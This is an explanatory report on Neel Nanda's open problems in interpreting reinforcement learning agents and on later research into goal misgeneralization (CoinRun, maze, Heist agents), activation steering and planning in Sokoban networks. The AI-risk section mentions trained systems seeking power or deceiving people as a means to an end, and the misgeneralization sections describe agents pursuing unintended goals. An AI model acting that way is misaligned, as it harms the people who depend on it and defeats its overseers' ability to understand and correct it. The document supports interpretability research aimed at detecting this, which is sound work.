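# Neel Nanda's Open Problems in Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents

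## What the list asks and why

*200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* is a list of 21 research problems about neural networks that learn from reward. Neel Nanda published it in January 2023 as the ninth post in the sequence *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, much as an engineer might recover a program's source code from the compiled file. Nanda had worked on it at the AI company Anthropic. By early 2023, according to the research podcast AXRP (2023), he was working independently and producing resources to help build the field.

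Nanda opens the post by saying that his expertise is in language models, not reinforcement learning, and that his views are "fairly uninformed takes" that probably miss relevant earlier work. He names two papers as the main attempts he has seen to reverse engineer reinforcement learning systems, and adds that he knows both lead authors. There was already a wider literature, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorted into a taxonomy. Nanda's statement that he hasn't seen much work is therefore best read as referring to reverse engineering in the strict sense, and as made from memory.

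### Agents, policies and values

In reinforcement learning (RL) an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards that depend on what happens, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The part of the network that turns an observation s into probabilities over actions a is the policy, written π(a|s). Many agents also have a value output, which estimates the reward still to come:

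V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. *Understanding RL Vision* explains that in the platform game CoinRun, where the only reward comes at the end of the level, this quantity is roughly the agent's chance of finishing.

Policy gradient methods train the policy directly. After a stretch of play, they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the value output predicted and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. Of these methods, Nanda is most interested in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) because he believes it is the main one used on language models. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy from the one that gathered the data. In Q-learning, the network instead estimates the total reward that would follow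 each possible action, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

Both methods are usually model-free, meaning that the agent isn't given a model of how its environment responds to actions. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses built-in rules of the game to search ahead. If a model-free agent looks ahead at all, it must do so using weights learned during training.

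### Ways of looking inside

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting an enemy and lowering the value estimate.

Work on the list repeatedly uses two tools, linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations. Given a vector of activations h, it computes w·h + b, and the researcher fits w and b on examples where the fact is known. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read off, though the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network does use it. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a second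 input, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Both tools are what *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* calls post-hoc methods, because neither changes the network's weights.

### The questions behind the problems

Nanda wants to know how far RL agents model their environment and how far they are a "big bundle of learned heuristics". He also asks how much the answer depends on whether the agent is model-free. In a maze, an agent that relies on heuristics might follow rules like "turn right where the wall ends", while an agent with a model could work out where the turn leads before taking it. The two may behave identically on familiar mazes, so watching them play reveals little about which kind of agent each one is. Nanda also asks whether agents reason explicitly about their own future actions, and what a circuit for that would look like.

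Other questions concern whether a network internally represents the goal it is pursuing, and whether a researcher can find that representation. Nanda is most interested in cases where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from the more familiar failure in which the designer wrote a flawed reward, because here the agent learns an unintended goal even though the specification was correct. Nanda hopes such cases will yield evidence for or against inner optimization, the idea that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve its own objective. In the introduction to the sequence, he sets a harder test, which is to predict from a new network's weights, before running it, whether its goal will misgeneralize. He also asks whether agents ever simulate other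 agents, especially in settings with several players.

Nanda expects the hardest question to be how circuits form. An image classifier learns from a fixed dataset, whereas an RL agent keeps collecting new data whose distribution shifts. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* uses this contrast to explain why debugging tools for ordinary training fit RL badly. Suppose a key opens a door with a reward behind it. Picking up the key is very useful to an agent that reliably walks to the door afterwards, but useless to one that wanders off. The value of picking up the key therefore depends on skills the agent may not yet have, and it changes during training although the environment stays the same. Nanda would like to see what happens in an agent's circuits when it stumbles on a better strategy of this kind and keeps it.

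Nanda connects this work to AI risk through two claims. He thinks it fairly likely that artificial general intelligence, whatever form it takes, will involve a significant amount of RL. He also thinks that training systems at or above human level to find creative ways of optimizing a reward is particularly likely to produce dangerous behaviour, because the systems may seek power or deceive people as a means to an end, or pursue sophisticated long-term goals of their own. He states both claims as expectations and doesn't argue for either at length. He criticizes much existing alignment work for being speculative or for inferring what is inside a model from how it behaves. That inference is weakest in the most important cases, since a capable model could do a task equally well whether it is deceiving its users or trying to help them.

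Nanda is less sure that the work is tractable. Deep RL systems are neural networks, so the usual techniques should apply, but he expects these systems to be harder to reverse engineer than networks trained in the ordinary way.

### The 21 problems

Nanda rates each problem by difficulty on a scale he set out in the introduction to the sequence:

- A: a good beginner's problem, a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
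- B: approachable for beginners, but a project of several weeks at least.
- C: harder or vaguer, easily a two- to three-month internship.
- D: ambitious, and only a rough idea that still needs scoping.

A rating given as a range means that the problem has easy and hard versions. Nanda stars the problems he finds exciting, which are 17 of the 21 here. He calls the ratings rough guesses and warns that a B in this post is probably harder than a B elsewhere in the sequence.

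Several problems start from existing systems. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both built agents whose goals misgeneralize. A decision transformer learns from recorded play to predict actions, given the total reward still wanted. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced algorithm distillation, which trains a transformer on the whole learning history of another RL algorithm to predict each action from the history before it. Guez and colleagues trained model-free agents that showed some signs of planning. CarperAI, an open-source research group, was preparing a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a learned model of human preferences as the reward.

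| Kind of system | No. | Rating | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style game players | 8.1 | B–C* | Replicate some of the AlphaZero concept work on Leela Chess Zero |
| | 8.2 | C–D* | Try the same on an open-source Go program |
| | 8.3 | C–D* | Train a small AlphaZero on a simple game such as tic-tac-toe and try it there |
| | 8.4 | D* | Extend the Leela work: find how the network computes a feature |
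| Agents with misgeneralized goals | 8.5 | B–C* | Explain one example from Langosco or Shah and colleagues |
| | 8.6 | B* | Start with the tiny Tree and Monster Gridworld networks |
| | 8.7 | C* | Predict the misgeneralization of a CoinRun agent |
| Transformers trained on recorded behaviour | 8.8 | B–C* | Apply transformer circuit methods to a decision transformer |
| | 8.9 | B–C* | Train and interpret an algorithm distillation model |
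| RLHF language models | 8.10 | D* | Interpret CarperAI's model: how does it differ from an ordinary one? |
| | 8.11 | C | Look for circuits for longer-term planning |
| | 8.12 | C* | Interpret its reward model |
| | 8.13 | D* | Train and interpret a toy RLHF model, then larger ones |
| Model-free agents that may plan | 8.14 | C | Train a small agent like those of Guez and colleagues and look for evidence of planning |
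| Small agents trained from scratch | 8.15 | B | Policy gradients on a gridworld |
| | 8.16 | B–C* | Policy gradients on an OpenAI Gym task |
| | 8.17 | C* | Policy gradients on an Atari game such as Pong |
| | 8.18 | B–D | Any of these with Q-learning instead |
| Any agent above | 8.19 | B–D* | Train a second network to copy the agent, interpret the copy, and look for its circuits in the original |
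| | 8.20 | B–D* | Extend an understanding of the finished agent to its training |
| Free choice | 8.21 | A–D* | Pick any RL paper and reverse engineer an agent from it |

This report uses Nanda's problem numbers. He includes the exercise of training a one-layer decision transformer on a toy problem under 8.8. The community spreadsheet for the sequence gives that exercise its own number, so its later numbers are one higher than his.

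Problem 8.19 is based on Nanda's suspicion that RL leaves an agent's network cluttered with "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early in training and later became useless. A second network trained only to reproduce the finished agent's outputs would not need to develop these circuits, so it might be easier to interpret. If Nanda is right, the copy's circuits should also appear in the original, alongside the vestigial ones.

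### How Nanda would go about it

Most of Nanda's advice is about simplifying the problem. He suggests training the smallest network that can do the task, in an environment with a limited set of distinct states and actions, where the current state tells the agent everything it needs. But balancing a pole on a cart is probably too simple to be interesting, as is any task that a network can solve by memorizing a fixed series of moves. He also suggests thinking in advance about what algorithm the network might learn. He holds the preference for small networks weakly, because in his experience small language models were easier to interpret than large ones, but small image models were harder.

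Once there is an agent to study, Nanda recommends looking for two nearly identical inputs that lead it to do importantly different things. In an invented gridworld, for example, an agent stands at a junction. The short route to the exit runs east through a door four cells away, and the long route runs west. The agent steps east if the door is open and west if it is closed. The two inputs differ only in the door's cell, so whatever changes the agent's choice must start there, and comparing the two runs cancels out everything else the network computes about the map.

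Suppose the researcher measures the agent's preference as its score for east minus its score for west, where the scores are the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. The preference is +3 with the door open and −3 with it closed. Like other convolutional networks, this one keeps a set of activations for each cell of the map at each layer. The researcher runs the network on the open-door map and pastes in activations from the closed-door run, one cell and layer at a time. Pasting at the door's cell in an early layer lowers the preference to −2, which is five sixths of the full difference. In a late layer, pasting at the door's cell has no effect, but pasting at the agent's own cell lowers the preference to −3. The network has therefore moved the information about the door to the place where it chooses a step, and the researcher can look for the circuit between those two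 layers.

This would not yet show planning, because a network that had memorized "door closed, go west" would give the same numbers. To rule that out, the researcher would need more pairs, with the door moved elsewhere or a second door on the western route. Patching can also miss parts of the network that matter. Nanda notes in his introduction to the sequence that when researchers delete an important component of the language model GPT-2 Small, a later one takes over. The same kind of backup in an agent could make an important component seem unimportant.

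The example also fits a division that Nanda recommends keeping in mind, into "sensory neurons", analysis and "motor neurons". In Pong, the sensory part would turn pixels into the ball's position and velocity, the analysis would determine how to respond, and the motor part would convert that response into a paddle movement. He doesn't expect the parts to line up neatly with layers. A single layer may still be doing sensory processing while it begins the analysis.

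Nanda advises anyone who wants to study training to first understand the finished agent, at least in the respects that matter, and reduce that understanding to a few measurements. The researcher can then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Crude automated measurements are acceptable if they agree with more careful methods on the final network. He also advises making the training run exactly repeatable and saving many copies. But he thinks RL may be a poor place for a newcomer to start.

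### What became of the list

Jay Bailey made a spreadsheet of the whole sequence so that people could sign up for problems and report results. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* links to finished work on small algorithmic tasks, including sorting lists and adding numbers. The reinforcement learning rows show much less activity. The later web version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists one group working on them. As of 10 April 2023, Victor Levoso and others were reimplementing algorithm distillation to attempt problem 8.9. People had to send in entries, so a blank row is weak evidence that nobody tried the problem.

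Levoso's interest seems to have begun in the comments under Nanda's post. A reader whose code repository has the name victorlf4 reported there that a one-layer decision transformer trains successfully on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. He shared the code and said he was looking into algorithm distillation first.

The page shows four forum posts that link back to the list, apart from the introduction to the sequence. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* came out in February 2023 and *Exploratory Analysis of RLHF Transformers with TransformerLens* in April 2023. *Pacing Outside the Box*, on networks that learn to plan in the puzzle game Sokoban, came out in July 2024, and *SafeRLHub*, a teaching resource, in June 2025. A link shows that an author knew of the list, but not that the list prompted the work. Other research took up the same questions with no visible connection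 to the list. Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* addresses problem 8.8 almost exactly, but it does not appear among the posts that link back, and Bloom credits the idea to a suggestion from Paul Colognese.

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the sequence's introduction, saying that the sequence was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. As an example of what it lacked, he gave sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The note applies to the whole sequence, and Nanda did not say that anyone had solved the reinforcement learning problems. The Sokoban post appeared six days later.

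## Goals inside maze and platform-game agents

The best-known agent with a misgeneralized goal plays CoinRun. It starts at the left of the level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

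To give goal misgeneralization a formal definition, Langosco's team compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the path's probability averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over arbitrary fixed policies. The agent misgeneralizes if its reward is low and, on average over its paths,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small gridworld, this test classified a policy that walked to the goal's old position as goal-directed, but not one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the CoinRun agent is labeled goal-directed based on watching it play. The definition also doesn't require the network to represent a goal. Problem 8.5 is to find out what is happening inside the network.

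The agent's behavior fit both "run right" and "run to the wall", so Langosco's team made the end wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases, but the network's value output peaked just before the wall. The coin's visibility did not significantly affect the value output. The network had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in its policy and value outputs.

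Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the mistake, and Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. Raw success rates can be misleading because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), which presents a training method for correcting the goal, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline and 65.42% for the new method.

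### What a CoinRun network holds about the coin

Jacob Hilton and his collaborators had already examined a CoinRun agent's internals in *Understanding RL Vision*. They used attribution, which divides the agent's value estimate among the activations of one layer. Each activation's share is its size multiplied by the value estimate's sensitivity to it, averaged as the whole layer is scaled from zero to its actual activations. In the third of five convolutional layers, the shares grouped into recognizable features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the value estimate and hazards lowered it.

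The team checked this by editing the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels instead of 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised this to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

Langosco's team tested this published model on levels with the coin moved, and it ran past the coin too. A network can evidently have a coin feature that raises its value estimate and still not go after coins. One reason is that the attributions explained the value output, while the policy output chooses the moves. Another is that a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every training level. Suppose seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2 points. As *Understanding RL Vision* points out, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin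 and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same on every training level, but a coin alone in the middle would add 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

When Langosco's team recomputed the attributions on levels with moved coins, the coin mostly lost its positive attribution. But those levels came from a newer version of the game than the one the model had trained on, so the coin's position wasn't the only change.

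Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied the question indirectly by training a helper to decide when a misgeneralizing agent should hand control to an expert on levels with moved coins. A helper given the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh's team suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they examined only one late layer and the helper may not have used all the information in it. Linear probes for the coin at every layer would be a more direct test. A coin feature that appears in early layers but fades before the output would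 fit both studies, though they used different networks.

Other work on CoinRun examines the agent's circuits less closely. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, trains a network to simulate the game so that gradients can trace the causes of an action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a behavioural test of intention: if the agent would act the same way with the coin guaranteed, it did not intend to get the coin. By that test, the agent that always runs right did not intend to get it. Problem 8.7 asks researchers to use interpretability techniques to predict the misgeneralization, but none of this work does so, since the researchers already knew how the agent behaved in each case.

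The agents in the two gridworlds that Nanda suggests for problem 8.6 have much smaller networks. In Monster Gridworld, the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. It trains in short episodes, when monsters are usually around, but in longer episodes it keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone. In Tree Gridworld, the agent is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing, and it learns to chop so fast that it nearly wipes them out. Nanda's advice about nearly identical inputs suits Monster Gridworld well, because comparing two grids that differ only by one monster would show whether anything in the network connects shields with monsters.

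### A mouse, a maze and eleven channels

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied another agent from Langosco's team in much more depth, a mouse that looks for cheese. Nanda gave feedback on their project proposal. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, and its input at every step is the whole maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

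The team first tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the top-right corner. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. A logistic regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, while always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was near the top-right corner, few steps from the decision square, or close to that square in a straight line.

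The straight-line effect is odd, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's drive to pursue it. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and among 13 networks from the same family, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

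The regression predicts misgeneralization, but it doesn't solve problem 8.7. It uses features of the maze and no activations, and the team could fit it only after watching the mouse in thousands of new mazes.

The team then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They picked out 11 channels by eye whose positive activations follow the cheese around the maze. If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was somewhere else.

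So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with something else. A second measurement was less clear. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swaps changed action probabilities by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it in a random place. The same swaps in 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. The team acknowledged that the result was weaker than their hypothesis predicted, though an average over all squares may hide large changes at the few where the mouse has a real choice.

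#### Steering the mouse

The next step was to write to these channels instead of reading them. The team set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 alone. The mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there. To measure this, they used the normalized path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target:

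P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Suppose the path has three steps, and the policy gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and its cube root is about 0.71.

On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, averaged over all possible targets, editing channel 55 gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are per step, so on a ten-step path they would mean a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of going straight to the target. The measure is harsh, because a mouse that takes one wrong turn and corrects it counts as a failure. Retargeting raised the score even for squares far from the usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

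They also tried an edit that needs no knowledge of individual channels. Let A(maze, cheese, start) be the layer's activations with the mouse at its starting square. The cheese vector is

v = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

and at every later step the team replaced the activations A with A + αv. If an activation is 4 with cheese and 1 without, its entry in v is 3, and setting α = −1 lowers that activation by 3 throughout the maze. At the starting square this simply restores the activations of a maze without cheese. Elsewhere it need not, because the activations also depend on where the mouse stands.

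Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector sharply reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disturbance alone. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position.

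The team made a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a copy whose open squares extended higher up. Adding the vector made the mouse go further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

### A goal, or a belief about the cheese?

The team first published the work in March 2023 as a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader asked why channel 55 wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is, arguing that this belief is what should straightforwardly change when someone moves the cheese.

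One reply was that a motivation has to consist of parts that aren't motivations. The team used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. On that definition, changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location changes the motivation. Another reply was that several channels encode the cheese's position, but they seem to start computations that encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions.

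The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, a false belief could lead it to do almost anything. Controlling it would require finding the part that holds its values. The team agreed about control and said they were mainly interested in how training builds motivations.

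Most of the experiments favour the reader's interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often produces the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the maze, though not in every maze. Adding it has no effect, which makes sense if the network already registers the cheese clearly. The vector also stops working when the cheese is somewhere else, as expected if it signals cheese at a particular location. The best evidence for the team's interpretation is that channels 55 and 42 both track the cheese but affect the mouse's movement differently. However, the team had not worked out how later layers use either channel, and a preference for cheese over the corner would have to take effect in those layers.

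### An agent with several targets

In a maze with one object, it is hard to tell whether an agent is representing where the cheese is or that it should go there. A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, used Heist, a game with four objects. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Langosco's team had adapted Heist for another example of misgeneralization. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, but it hoarded keys and sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the on-screen pictures of keys it already held.

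The Cape Town agent was trained with PPO and has five convolutional layers. To find out how it represents its targets, the author put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor. The same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and their activity over an episode followed nearly the same course for each, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another. The author found no equivalent of the cheese channels. Some first-layer channels specialized in one object, but later layers merged these signals.

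If activation strength encodes the agent's target, changing every activation by the same amount might switch the target. To test this, the author built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without intervention, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. When the author added 4.8 to every activation in one late convolutional layer, it took the green key in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. In an earlier layer, adding only 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75% of trials, so no simple rule links the number added or subtracted to the object the agent takes.

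The likely mechanism is a map of places still to visit. Activations are strongly negative over those places and rise towards zero as the agent collects what is there. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. A positive offset therefore makes the network's state resemble its state later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key.

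To test the map directly, the author set the activations over three of the four arms to zero. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained.

A uniform offset contains no information about location, so it can't work by giving the agent a false belief about where the green key is. But it could give the agent a false belief about which keys it has already collected, while later layers, where the offset isn't applied, set the order of the targets. The dispute about goals and beliefs therefore remains open.

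The author also trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers, expecting them to separate the four objects into different features. The features again responded to several objects at different strengths, which the author takes as confirmation that the network uses the same channels for several objects. But the autoencoders reproduced the layers almost perfectly, perhaps partly by copying the channels they were meant to separate.

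In another experiment, the author redirected the agent by setting single channels to chosen values at one location. Most of the values that worked were well outside the network's normal range. The author cautions that such edits, like the offsets, show what the weights can be made to do but may not show how the agent chooses a target in ordinary play. Setting activations to zero is stronger evidence because it stays within the normal range. Most of the results come from one saved copy of one small network.

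### Goals from training history, and other small agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to predicting goals in advance, but from an agent's training history, not its activations. They trained small maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, and then trained most of them again on a second object. Afterwards, they gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. One score per object was enough to describe most of these choices, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

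P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features.

Brown and Young predict an agent's preferences from its training alone by simulating a few variables that determine which objects attract it. At each simulated training stage, they adjust the variables to make reaching that stage's goal more likely. The method predicted preferences accurately, including for unseen types of training sequence, but it does not locate those preferences in the network.

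Even simple patterns may not hold from one set-up to another. In these mazes, shape usually guided the agents more than colour did, but an agent that Langosco's team had trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a faster version of that maze, built to compare 100 agents that differ only in their random seeds.

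These maze agents are close to the one Nanda proposed studying in problem 8.15, a small policy-gradient agent in a gridworld, although most of them see pixels and he recommended simpler inputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* had already studied agents that play Atari games, the subject of problem 8.17, using saliency maps to show which parts of the screen influence an agent's decisions and how this changes during learning. A saliency map can show that a Pong agent depends on the ball, but not what the network computes from it.

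The CoinRun, maze and Heist agents all learned with PPO, so studying them does little to address problem 8.18, which is to do the same work on Q-learning agents. The comparison would be useful because the policy of Langosco's CoinRun agent diverged from its value estimates, and a Q-learning agent has no separate policy output that could diverge in this way.

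## Planning inside Sokoban and chess networks

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, a wrong move can be permanent, unlike a wrong turn in a maze. The player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets, one box at a time, and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also block the corridor to another box. An agent that takes each reward as soon as it can will therefore fail levels that an agent that plans ahead would solve.

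Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban without giving it a model of the game. Because it is recurrent, the network carries a state from one move to the next. The state is laid out like the board, with a separate set of activations for each square. The version researchers have mostly studied has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

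Guez's team judged planning by behaviour, looking for success on unfamiliar levels, learning from little data, and better play with more time to compute. The DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. It lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained on four. When the team made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, its success rate rose by about 5%.

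This suggests planning but doesn't prove it, because a large collection of heuristics might also generalize well and take a few steps to settle. The team questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, whatever its mechanism. The mechanism does matter to Nanda, who asks in problem 8.14 for evidence from inside such an agent.

### Reading a plan and rewriting it

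*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it chooses actions by forming such sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. This definition doesn't include the usual requirement of an explicit world model, but unlike Guez's criteria, it concerns what happens inside the network. The team tests for planning by probing the network for future moves, observing how the plans form, and then editing them to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

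They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. For squares that the agent would enter by moving up, a probe on a 3 × 3 patch of last-layer activations scored 0.87, compared with 0.33 for a probe on the same patch of the raw board.

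The probes' predictions form chains of arrows between boxes and targets when drawn over the board. Over successive ticks, several chains grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes a chain runs through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind the box, and a longer route later replaces it. Sometimes two chains lead to the same target until one switches to another target. Bush's team interprets these changes as evaluation. The evidence for evaluation is the weakest part of the test because it relies on examples the researchers picked and interpreted by eye.

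The editing experiments are more rigorous. The team added the probe's vector for a class, such as "right", to the activations at a square. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction's vector at the start of the long one, and counted the edit as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

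| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade ones. The edits show that the agent acts on these representations, but not how the network computes them. A heuristic that produced a whole route in a single step would also pass this part of the test.

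Another experiment makes that less likely. The team built levels with one box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one step at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. During the wait, the probes showed a path growing back from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the mouth. A fixed rule about boxes near corridors would not need more time for longer corridors, but any computation that passes information from square to square would. The result is therefore better evidence of step-by-step computation than of weighing one plan against another.

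### Pacing before a push

An agent might learn to take extra time if it helps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that their DRC often walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. The forum post *Pacing Outside the Box* is based on this work.

Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, before the agent has much chance to make an irreversible mistake. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these early circles. When the team replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The agent's plan was also worse when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments, and it improved faster during the circle.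 These results are good evidence that circling gives the agent more time to compute, though the team thinks a small share of the circles are accidents.

The same paper is more cautious than Bush's about what the network is computing. It reserves the word "search" for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. The team trained a probe to predict the value of each plan, but it failed. The benefit of waiting also didn't correlate with how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed on the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. The failed probe is weak evidence, because the network could store values in a form that the probe can't read.

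### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the DRC's hidden state by hand, largely without probes, and found that 59 hold parts of the plan directly. For example, a high activation on a square in a "box down" channel means a box on that square will be pushed down. These path channels record what the agent will do at a location, unlike the cheese-tracking channels in the maze network, which record where something is.

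Suppose a box starts on square A and has to reach the target T:

```
A  .  .
B  .  .
C  D  T
```

The agent pushes it down from A and B, then right from C and D. In the finished plan, "down" is active on A and B, and "right" on C and D. The real network has several channels for each direction, but in simplified form it builds the plan like this:

1. Kernels that read the board activate "down" on A, where the box is, and "right" on D, beside the target. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square.
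2. Extension kernels lengthen both ends. The forward kernel for "down" carries the activation from A to B, where the push would put the box. The backward kernel for "right" carries it from D to C.
3. A turning kernel lets "down" on B activate "right" on C, which joins the two pieces. Turning kernels are weaker than straight ones, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
4. Negative inputs at the target stop the path from running past it. Walls have the same effect.
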